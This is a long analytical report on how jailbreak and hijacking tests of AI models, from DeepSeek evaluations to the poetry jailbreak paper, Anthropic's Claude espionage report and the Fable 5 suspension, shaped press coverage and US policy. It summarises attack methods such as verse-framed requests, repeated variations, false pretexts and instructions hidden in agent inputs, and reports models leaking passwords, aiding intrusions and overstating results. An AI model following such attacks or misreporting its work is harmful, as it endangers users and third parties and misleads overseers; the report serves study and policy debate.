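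CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528 and the newer V3.1) with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 public and private benchmarks. NIST, its parent agency, summarised the results in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests made with a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models.

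The evaluation also measured agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads while working for someone else. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than those built on leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords. Ticong (2025) reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that R1 tried to send out security codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models.

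Hijacking is a much better reason for a device ban than jailbreaking, because it harms the user. An official who lets an agent read incoming email could lose a password without doing anything wrong. But the officials who issued bans in January and February 2025 did not have this evidence, and their bans applied equally to people who only wanted to chat.

Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, called the report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". LaHood told Axios he hoped the report would encourage more bipartisan support for the device ban. He had introduced the bill for the ban almost eight months earlier, so the report gave him a new argument for it.

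### Criticisms of the comparison

Eric Hartford, who makes AI models without safeguards, published the most detailed attack on the evaluation. *The Demonization of DeepSeek* called it "a political hit piece disguised as science". Hartford's best point was that people who use DeepSeek's app send information to servers in China, but people who download the model and run it at home send nothing to anyone. NIST had counted downloads as evidence of a growing national security risk without making that distinction clear in its announcement.

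Hartford accepted that DeepSeek's models were easier to jailbreak and attributed this to less spending on safety training. Hartford also criticised CAISI for not testing other open models, such as Llama and Mistral, or early American ones. A comparison with Llama would have been useful, given the 96% that Cisco recorded for it. But Hartford was wrong to say that the evaluation included no other open models, since it included gpt-oss, which is open-weight. Hartford's essay even described a version of gpt-oss as "hilariously easy to jailbreak". NIST's announcement gave a single figure of 8% for its American reference models, so it does not show how well gpt-oss resisted.

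Hartford also objected that outsiders can't reproduce results from the private benchmarks. This is a fair complaint about any particular score, but there are reasons to keep the questions private. Developers can train their models to do well on public questions, and a public list of dangerous questions would itself be a hazard.

Another problem is that CAISI compared different kinds of products. Ticong wrote that CAISI had run the models from local copies, but this can't be true of GPT-5 or Opus 4, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not release their parameters. CAISI must have reached those two through their makers' systems, which may include filters in addition to the model's own training. Someone deciding whether to run DeepSeek on their own computers needs this comparison, but it is less suitable for judging how well each company trained its model to refuse.

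DeepSeek drew a similar distinction in September 2025, when Nature published its paper on R1. The company acknowledged that jailbreaks could make R1 produce dangerous content and rated the model's own safety as moderate, about level with GPT-4o. It said the extra filtering on its hosted service made R1 safer. Cisco's results of 100% for R1 and 86% for GPT-4o are roughly consistent with the company's rating. Huawei and Zhejiang University produced a modified version, DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei said blocked nearly all common threats, according to Ticong.

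CAISI does not seem to have replied to Hartford, but its later work counters part of the charge of bias. In 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's best model cost more to use than a comparable American one. The following spring, CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than its American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI would have had little reason to publish that if it only wanted to discourage people from using Chinese AI.

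### Chinese models in 2026

CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro, released on 1 May 2026, covered capability and cost. CAISI estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier, but it published no jailbreak results. A June letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cited the evaluation and a Wall Street Journal story, which was about the White House reining in CAISI and not about a jailbreak.

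FAR.AI ran the missing safety test, and its *Security Stress Test* reported that attackers with little skill could bypass V4 Pro's safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested, including weapons and cyberattacks. A public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor worked unchanged, even through DeepSeek's own service, where the company could have added a filter.

Z.ai, another Chinese company, did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), completed in July, described the model's safeguards and security as "mixed". CAISI asked the model 30 openly malicious questions about hacking, with and without the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of the questions either way, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. It also withstood every public hijacking attack CAISI tried.

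The same model refused none of CAISI's ten practical tasks in developing software exploits. Its refusals apparently depended on whether a request sounded malicious. In biology it answered fewer sensitive questions than other Chinese models but many more than the American ones. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported a harsher verdict from the non-profit SaferAI. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hacking or biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

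CAISI was more open about its method this time. It said it had tested the American models with their makers' filters switched on and the Chinese models without added filters, as a person running them at home would use them. It warned that tests through the Chinese companies' own services might give different results. It called its figures a lower bound on the ease of misuse because they covered only prompting, not the removal of a model's refusals.

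On 23 July 2026 CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published a joint test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. In one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, and the best American models did considerably better. Still, a model that can do this gives a user far more hacking ability than R1 could in January 2025, so weak safeguards now matter more.

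Some writers have used such results to argue for restrictions. Just Security published a proposal for American testing standards that would cover jailbreaks, hijacking and "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary", and predicted that no Chinese model would come close to passing. GLM-5.2's resistance to public jailbreaks and hijacking makes that prediction less certain for the technical tests. The ideological test would exclude Chinese models even if their safeguards matched American ones.

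American models have also faced scrutiny. In *Proprietary Problems*, a report for Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) described how leading closed models "collapse" when an attacker keeps trying over several turns of conversation. They argued that a single success rate from one-turn prompts may not be enough to base a security decision on.

### Whether the tests changed anything

The evidence that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak is strong. Kela, Cisco and Adversa had a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, but FAR.AI is a non-profit, CAISI is a government body, and DeepSeek itself conceded part of the point. The tests reached similar results by different methods. Reporters were right to cover the finding, although articles that compared R1 only with o1 made a difference between companies look like a difference between countries.

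The coverage did not affect DeepSeek the way bad publicity affected Microsoft in 2023. More than a year after the headlines, an old jailbreak still worked on DeepSeek's newest model, V4 Pro. The company could have trained the model differently or filtered its own service, but it may have had little reason to. According to NIST, downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, so the stories did not visibly deter developers. Several people who commented on Cisco's post said they preferred a model with fewer restrictions.

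The coverage probably did not cause the bans either. Officials gave other reasons and had already treated TikTok in the same way, and Italy acted before the main test appeared. Meta's Llama 3.1 had nearly the same result in that test, but none of these measures applied to it, which suggests that weak safeguards were not the reason for them.

Jailbreak results became politically useful later, once a government agency produced them. LaHood used CAISI's evaluation to seek votes for a bill he had already written, and Lutnick used it to promote American products. Neither man needed press coverage to learn about the findings. The January stories may have helped create the expectation that CAISI would examine DeepSeek's security, but DeepSeek's low costs and its effect on the stock market would have attracted Washington's attention even without those stories.

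## Stories about weapons instructions, poems and hacking, 2025 to spring 2026

Most of the DeepSeek coverage was about how often a model failed a test. Several later stories were about what a jailbroken model might help someone do, such as make a weapon or break into a company's network. One of them, Anthropic's report that state-backed hackers had misused Claude, led a congressional committee to ask the company to testify. Tests by journalists and academics also got plenty of coverage, but there is little sign that they changed any law or product.

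### NBC News tests OpenAI's models

Journalists had tried jailbreaks before, usually to check whether ones found by other people still worked. In October 2025, NBC News ran enough of its own tests on OpenAI's models to report success rates. Its reporters used a jailbreak to ask for help with explosives and chemical and biological weapons. Abdullahi (2025) summarised the results for the technology site TechRepublic in *OpenAI Models Caught Handing Out Weapons Instructions*.

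OpenAI's two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, gave explicit answers to 243 of 250 harmful requests (97.2%). The jailbreak worked on GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of the company's main model, in 49% of attempts, and it also worked on o4-mini. GPT-5 itself refused in all 20 tests.

Twenty tests are too few to show that a model is safe, since a model that complies with a tenth of requests would still refuse all 20 about 12% of the time. GPT-5 did clearly resist better than GPT-5-mini. But ChatGPT sometimes switched users to GPT-5-mini when they reached a usage limit, so a person could start with the model that passed and end with the one that failed half the time.

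TechRepublic opened its article by saying that a few keystrokes and one clever prompt were all it took, and gave GPT-5's result further down. The success rates count explicit answers, whether or not the instructions would have worked. Seth Donoughe of the biosecurity group SecureBio told NBC that a lack of expert help had long held back groups seeking biological weapons, and that leading models now made such expertise much easier to get. Stef Batalis of Georgetown University pointed out that a company can't always tell a student's question about how viruses spread from a terrorist's.

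OpenAI replied that using its models to cause harm broke its rules, that it was constantly refining the models, and that it ran contests to find weaknesses. It announced no specific fix. It could not recall its open-weight models, but it could have changed GPT-5-mini, and may have done so without announcing it. The case is therefore weak evidence either way about how the company responds to the press.

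A reporter for Mother Jones (2026) tried something similar the following April. Using a free ChatGPT account, the reporter obtained extensive advice on carrying out a mass shooting before the safeguards ended the conversation after about 20 minutes. This single conversation showed that the ordinary product could fail badly, but not how often it would.

Florida's attorney general expanded an investigation into OpenAI that same month, before the magazine published its account in May. The investigation followed a deadly shooting at Florida State University by a suspect who had allegedly discussed an attack with ChatGPT beforehand. The shooting is a much more likely reason for the state's action than any journalist's test.

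### Advocacy groups turn findings into demands

NBC's story also quoted Sarah Myers West, a co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, an advocacy group. She said the results showed why models needed "robust pre-deployment testing" and that companies "can't be left to do their own homework". The institute put her comments on its website and directed readers to the story.

Testing before release makes particular sense for open-weight models. But NBC's results show only that OpenAI had released models with weak safeguards, not that it had failed to test them. Testing prevents such a release only if someone is willing or able to delay it, so West's demand depends on outside scrutiny as well as testing.

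In January, the Center for AI Policy (2025), another American advocacy group, had made a more specific demand, drawing on a December 2024 paper about jailbreaks that use a computer to try many variations of a request. Trying about 100 variations, which cost $20, gave at least a 50% chance of a substantive answer from GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. If every variation had the same independent chance of success, each would have worked about 0.7% of the time.

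The group concluded from this that "any terrorist with $20 and a laptop" would soon be able to get designs for highly destructive weapons. This conclusion goes well beyond the paper's finding, since a substantive answer may still be wrong.

The Center wanted a federal agency that could test developers' safety claims and delay a release. It urged Congress to reintroduce a bill that Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran, Angus King and Maggie Hassan had introduced in December, the month the paper came out. The paper gave the bill's supporters a new argument, much as CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek later did for supporters of LaHood's device ban. It can hardly have prompted the bill, because the senators must have been working on it before then.

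Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth*, also from 2025, made eight requests of policymakers, including more money and authority for CAISI, independent audits, confidential reporting of security incidents and tax credits for companies that invest in security. Like the Center, the group did not need a news story to find its evidence. It began with Anthropic's decision in May to activate stricter protections for Claude Opus 4, and then explained the research on why jailbreaks persist.

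A House hearing on AI and hacking in December 2025 gave lawmakers a chance to discuss these findings, but their opening statements mentioned neither NBC's tests nor the paper that the Center had used, according to the transcript, the House Homeland Security Committee's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). In a disclosure form published by the committee (2025), Anthropic's witness described the company's agreement to let CAISI test models before release as voluntary.

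### Requests written as verse

In November 2025 researchers at Icaro Lab in Italy reported that many chatbots would answer forbidden requests if a user wrote them as poems. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models from nine companies. The researchers wrote 20 poems by hand, on subjects including weapons and hacking. They also had a DeepSeek model turn 1,200 requests from a standard safety test into verse, so they could compare each poem with the original prose.

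The researchers put each request to each model once. Three AI models judged the answers, and people checked a sample.

| Model | Maker | Success rate, original prose | Success rate, same requests in verse | Success rate, 20 handwritten poems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 10.2% | 66.7% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2-Exp | DeepSeek | 7.5% | 71.9% | 95% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 5.1% | 43.4% | 70% |
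| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 2.0% | 5.5% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 1.1% | 6.1% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 2.3% | 0.6% | 10% |
| All 25 models | | 8.1% | 43.1% | 62% |

The word "universal" in the paper's title describes the results for Google's and DeepSeek's models far better than those for OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused slightly more often when the requests were in verse. The paper's text puts the Claude models at 45% to 55% on the handwritten poems, but its table gives 10%, 35% and 45%.

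According to the abstract, verse raised success rates by up to 18 times. Only Alibaba's Qwen3-Max came close to that, and it started from a very low 2.9%. Across all the models, the increase was about fivefold, which is still large.

Most of the press used the 62% rate, which came from the 20 handwritten poems. The paper gives no results for the same requests in prose, so this rate does not show how much the verse contributed. The 1,200 converted requests are better evidence because the paper gives their results in both prose and verse.

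Few outside researchers seem to have criticised the paper in print, but its methods have some evident weaknesses. All three AI judges were also among the 25 models tested. They could count an answer as unsafe because the model had agreed to help, even if it gave no useful detail. Bisconti and colleagues acknowledged that AI judges tend to overcount harmful answers, but believed that their strict approach had, if anything, made their rates too low.

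One of the researchers, Matteo Prandi, also questioned the label, telling The Verge that "adversarial riddles" would have been more accurate, but that "poetry was probably a much better name". Poetry made for better headlines, but the difference matters for defence because a filter trained to detect rhyme might miss a riddle in prose.

The researchers withheld the poems that had worked and printed a harmless one about baking a cake. Prandi said the originals were too dangerous to release, but also that the technique was something "almost everybody can do". If so, keeping 20 examples private offers limited protection, since the paper's title already reveals the idea. Withholding them also makes the 62% figure harder for other researchers to check.

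The decision to withhold the poems gave the press a second story. Futurism, which had covered the paper in November, ran Landymore's *AI Researchers Say They've Invented Incantations Too Dangerous to Release* a month later. Its headline was about the secrecy, but the article also reported that some models had resisted well, including one on which the poems never worked. DW's *AI language models duped by poems* (2025) presented the withholding as a routine precaution. Its interview with another of the researchers, Federico Pierucci, was mainly about why verse might work, which the team could not yet explain.

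Other outlets focused on the most frightening subject, nuclear weapons. The Week, for example, published *Poems can force AI to reveal how to make nuclear weapons*, although the two handwritten poems about nuclear material had worked on only 56% and 40% of the models, less often than those about hacking. Engadget reported in *AI chatbots can be tricked with poetry to ignore their safety guardrails* that results differed between models.

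The researchers warned the companies before publishing. Only Anthropic replied, according to eWeek's *AI's Safety Barriers Undermined by Poetic Jailbreaks* (2025), and Meta declined to comment. No company seems to have announced a fix in response to the coverage.

Six months later, The New York Times was still using poetry as its opening example of weak guardrails. The newspaper put the number of systems at 31 in an article that The Irish Times republished as *Fooling AI with poetry* (2026). Anthropic replied that Claude had several layers of protection and that "bypassing one doesn't bypass the others". The Italian team had not tested filters outside the models, so its results neither support nor contradict Anthropic's claim.

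The coverage did reach other researchers. *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025), a December follow-up, quotes The Guardian's description of the technique alongside the original paper. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also recorded the story in its database of AI incidents, as *AI Chatbots Bypassed by Poetic Jailbreaks, Generating Harmful Content* (2025). The entry is not a policy response. An AI system wrote the summary, and the OECD warns that such entries do not represent its official views.

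### Anthropic reports that hackers misused Claude

In a story that reached Congress, Anthropic announced on 13 November 2025 that hackers had jailbroken its model, Claude, and used it to break into other organisations' computers. They jailbroke it by misrepresenting who they were and what the work was for. Anthropic had "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored them.

Anthropic's full report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), says the hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases.

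Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from searching a network to attacking it. Claude also claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, which slowed the hackers down because they had to check its results.

Anthropic also made an error in its public summary, which originally said that Claude had made thousands of requests per second at the peak of the attack. The next day Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second, a rate much slower than first stated but still faster than a human hacker could work.

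Anthropic detected the hackers in mid-September and banned their accounts as it identified them over the next ten days. This was about seven weeks before it told the public, so press coverage did not cause the company's first response. The November report also said that the company had improved its classifiers for detecting hacking and was developing systems that would give earlier warning.

Publishing the report carried some risk for Anthropic because it showed that customers had misused its product for days or weeks before being stopped. It also let the company describe its repairs alongside the failure. The report argued that the abilities that had helped the hackers also made Claude "crucial for cyber defense", which gave potential customers a reason to buy it.

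### Doubts about how much Claude did

Several security researchers thought Anthropic had exaggerated. Daniel Card called the announcement "a marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could, as TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reported.

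Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that the report contained no technical traces of the attack that other organisations could search for on their own networks, and that existing tools could already detect the techniques it described. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for coming forward, but said that outsiders still could not tell which tasks AI had accelerated or how often people had to step in.

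Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, answered some of this in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said the company had shared the technical traces privately with other firms and research laboratories. He agreed that people had done the hardest part, building the software that directed Claude, but estimated that the operation would have taken a team of about ten without Claude. He said the company did not regard the operation as "fully automatic or fully agentic".

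These objections concern how much Claude contributed to the attack and whether any of it was new, not whether the attack happened. Klein's estimate is a direct claim about capability gain, which the verse paper and NBC's success rates do not provide, but it comes from the company and outsiders can't check it.

Politicians and reporters often dropped the qualifications. At the December hearing Representative Josh Brecheen spoke of attacks with "little to no human interaction". By April 2026 Politico was calling the episode the first documented case of a "fully automated cyberattack", which Klein had specifically denied.

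In April 2026, after Anthropic's improvements, the security firm LayerX found that a similar pretence still got Claude to attack a network. The New York Times article in The Irish Times reported that the weakness was still there weeks after LayerX told Anthropic about it, and noted that closing it could also stop companies from testing their own defences.

### Congress asks Anthropic to testify

On 26 November, 13 days after the announcement, the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify. In its letter, the committee cited Anthropic's report and a Wall Street Journal story published the same day as the report, and wrote that "subsequent press coverage" treated the attack as a turning point.

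This is direct evidence that press coverage reached the officials who responded, but weaker evidence that it caused their response. Most of the letter's details come from Anthropic's report, which the committee could have read without seeing the Journal's coverage.

The committee also used the press for its own purposes, giving its letters first to the news site Axios. The resulting story, *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025), included a statement from the chairman, Andrew Garbarino. The committee commended Anthropic for disclosing the attack, according to CyberScoop's *Congress calls on Anthropic CEO to testify on Chinese Claude espionage campaign*.

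Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, testified on 17 December instead of Amodei. IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing* noted that members concentrated on Anthropic's report. Andy Ogles, who chaired the hearing, thanked Anthropic for the report and said it had exposed some of the country's vulnerabilities.

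Members used the attack to support demands they already had reasons to make. Shri Thanedar, a Democrat, wanted Congress to renew a 2015 law, then about to expire, that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks. He also criticised President Trump for allowing sales of advanced chips to China. Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, objected in a written statement to staff cuts at the federal cybersecurity agency. Brecheen, a Republican, asked for the government and companies to share information faster.

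Graham supported sharing information and said industry and government should both keep evaluating what models can do. Asked about chips, he warned that Chinese laboratories with similar computing power could train models that were at least as good at hacking. He may well be right, but limiting their computing power would also hold back Anthropic's competitors. None of the three spoken opening statements proposed a legal standard for how well a model must resist jailbreaks.

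Similar findings that did not involve a foreign government seem to have had less effect on the committee. Earlier in 2025, researchers at New York University used a public version of ChatGPT to automate much of a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. In August, Anthropic reported that a criminal was using Claude to hack organisations, although people directed more of that work. There is no sign that either finding led the committee to request testimony.

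The comparison is imperfect, because the November case was also more automated. But the letter stressed that China had been able to use a commercial American AI system, and countering foreign threats is central to the committee's work. The hearing also covered cloud services and quantum computing, so the committee might have held some version of it anyway. Anthropic's report is probably why the company was invited and why its evidence dominated the discussion.

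### A demonstration for House members

At a closed-door session on 22 April 2026, researchers from NCITE let members of the House type requests into AI models without working safeguards. NCITE is a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, funded by the Department of Homeland Security. The House Homeland Security Committee confirmed the event in *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of 'Jailbroken' AI* (2026), a notice that reprints Politico's report. Battafarano's *NCITE Leads Congressional Workshop on "Jailbroken" AI Risks* gives the centre's own account.

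The models that the organisers called "jailbroken" had already been altered so that they rarely or never refused, so nobody had to trick them with a special prompt. The demonstration was therefore about the danger of altered models that people can download. Stronger safeguards on ChatGPT or Claude would not remove that danger. The organisers concealed the models' names but said that some were American and some foreign.

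Garbarino told reporters that one model had answered his question about a violent crime in under three seconds. Ogles was struck by how easily anyone could get such tools. Neither account describes any check on whether the answers were correct or better than a search engine's.

The researchers did not need the press to reach lawmakers, who saw the models for themselves before reading about the event. Reporters still received some of NCITE's research and interviewed members afterwards. Politico published its story the same day, and the committee reposted it two days later.

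Committee members brought up the demonstration again the following week, when OpenAI and Anthropic met them to discuss models with advanced hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). The clearest result was an invitation to return. On 1 September NCITE's researchers and students ran seven stations for members and staff from across Congress. NCITE (2026) said that the committee's members had been so shocked and impressed in April that they asked for a repeat. (The centre described the April audience as the 33-member committee, while Politico said that the briefing was for all House members.)

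Representative Don Bacon, whose district includes the centre, did not know about altered models of this kind until the researchers showed him. Reuters and other outlets had been writing about the misuse of open models since at least January, but those months of coverage had not reached him, even though he had a local reason to be interested. His experience alone can't show that demonstrations generally work better than articles. Pedro Allende, an under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, said that typing a request and seeing the answer was "irreplaceable in the eyes of a congressperson".

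The demonstration's effect on policy is less clear. A week after the April event, Garbarino and the chairman of the House committee on China opened an investigation into Chinese AI models. In the House Homeland Security Committee's announcement, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026), they cited the growing use of Chinese models and concern that Chinese companies were copying abilities from American ones without permission. Seeing what altered models would do may have added to Garbarino's concern, but the stated reasons are enough to explain the investigation.

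In July two other House members, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous models. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) linked their bill to a cyber incident involving OpenAI's own models, which the company had disclosed days earlier.

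## The suspension of Claude Fable 5, June 2026

On 12 June 2026, after a report of a jailbreak, the US government placed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and another Anthropic model, and Anthropic switched both off worldwide. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, described this as the first time the government had explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model. The hacker Pliny the Liberator had already claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, but the order followed private warnings from companies, chiefly Amazon, and officials did not give Pliny's claim as their reason.

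### The launch and Pliny's claim

Fable 5 came out of Anthropic's work on Mythos, a model the company had withheld from the public in April because of its hacking ability. Anthropic had shared an early version only through Project Glasswing, a programme that began with 12 American technology and financial firms and later added about 40 more software companies. On 9 June it released two successors built on the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went on general sale, with classifiers that diverted requests about hacking and other dangerous subjects to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

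Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic considered the model's guardrails good enough for a public release. The company had set the classifiers to block many probably harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. Security workers complained online that Fable 5 would not do basic defensive work.

Pliny soon announced on X that Fable 5 had produced useful information on hacking, chemistry and explosives, and posted screenshots and what were allegedly the model's hidden instructions. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. The company said Pliny had got the model to continue after it refused, but had not bypassed the separate classifiers.

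Anthropic said it had found no successful attacks in its usage records, but outsiders could not see those records, and the company had an obvious interest in denying the jailbreak. Its distinction between the model's refusals and the classifiers is still technically sound.

### Amazon's warning

Researchers at Amazon were also testing Fable 5 that week. They found a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding to White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a call scheduled about something else. The officials encouraged Jassy to raise it with the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the two spoke the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model.

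According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, Amazon called officials on Thursday night specifically to share its report, and at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning. Fortune's article, by contrast, traces the crisis to a remark on an unrelated call and mentions no other companies. Axios did not name the other companies or say what they had found, so it is hard to judge how much their calls added.

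Other outlets disagreed with both. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *The Once And Future Fable #3* quoted reports from the Financial Times and WIRED that placed Jassy's conversation on Friday. The Financial Times also said Jassy had raised broad concerns about leading models, not this jailbreak in particular.

It is also unclear who started the testing. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) noted that Amazon might have acted on its own, but that a source had told Politico the government asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. If the government did ask, officials were already worried about Fable 5 before Jassy said anything. Amazon would not discuss its conversations with governments. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to want the model shut down.

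All these accounts agree that the warning reached the government privately, though one report leaves some room for the public claim to have played a part. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* said officials were reportedly alarmed by Amazon's findings and those of another researcher who claimed to have jailbroken the model. It did not name the researcher, who could have been Pliny. But a source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company heard nothing about a national security threat until Friday, after Amazon's warning. If Pliny's posts had been enough to alarm the White House, it would probably have called Anthropic sooner.

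### The order of 12 June

On Friday senior officials tried to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) described the effort as frantic. According to Axios' source at Anthropic, the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, but did not explain the threat.

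The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It required Anthropic to get a licence before making either model available to any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

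The government apparently intended that result. That evening, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that the order meant the model could not be available. Lutnick replied, "That's the point," according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quoted.

Lawyers questioned whether the department had the power to issue the order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explained that the department had consistently treated remote use of software as not an export if no code or technology was transferred. A bill then before Congress would have given the department authority over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it had none. The law firm also found no precedent for applying a rule about foreign military intelligence, which refers to countries such as China and Russia, to every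 foreigner. One customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

### The government's case

David Sacks, an adviser to the administration and formerly its "AI czar", gave the fullest public defence of the order on Saturday 13 June. In a post reported in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had jailbroken the guardrails separating Fable 5 from Mythos's full hacking abilities. He said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and had acted "reluctantly" after Amodei refused. He added that the administration would lift the controls once Anthropic fixed the flaw.

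Sacks rejected Anthropic's view that the jailbreak was minor, arguing that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon must be serious. He added that the company had lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, yet had put keeping its consumer product online ahead of safety.

An administration official told Axios that the government treated Anthropic differently from its competitors because their models did not exceed the level Mythos had reached, and so did not pose the same threat. This is a reasonable answer to the objection that weaker models could find the same flaws. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model with different safeguards, so a gap in Fable 5's safeguards could in principle expose abilities that no weaker model had, even if the first people to exploit it had found nothing remarkable.

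Officials were also angry about how Anthropic had responded. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. Another source said in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic had at first insisted this was "not a real issue". A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to resolve the matter.

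The officials also complained, on weaker grounds, that Anthropic had failed to honour an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. The order invited companies to give the government early access to new models for testing. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) pointed out that the order said it should not be read as creating a licensing requirement. According to Mowshowitz, the testing process was not due to exist until 31 July. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times about the planned launch and heard no objection.

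The administration had an incentive to make Anthropic look unreasonable because it was already fighting the company in court over a separate matter and needed to justify an unprecedented order. Most of its case reached the public through unnamed officials. Sacks gave his account under his own name, but presented it as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government.

### Anthropic's case and the experts who supported it

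In its statement on Friday night, Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said the government had offered only verbal evidence. It said the vulnerabilities in the demonstration it had reviewed were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The company also argued that nobody could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, every leading developer would have to stop releasing models.

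Anthropic published more evidence later, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit code.

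The financial stakes for Anthropic were very high. Investors had recently valued the company at $965 billion, and it had filed to go public. Anthropic also ran the comparison itself.

Anthropic had privately sent the research paper to Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, who had designed programmes for reporting software flaws at Microsoft and the Pentagon. She believed she was the only outside expert to have read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris wrote that the researchers had got around a refusal by presenting a security review as ordinary code repair, and had then done several further steps by hand. Some of the flaws in the code were already public, and the researchers had planted others.

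Moussouris argued that this was not a jailbreak. Programmers who defend systems need a model that can find a bug, repair it and test the repair, and in her view no company could remove that ability without making its model worse at defence. Her description fits Anthropic's account of the exploit code, since a script that tests a repair may also show how to exploit the unrepaired version. Experts can therefore disagree about whether the same output is defensive or offensive.

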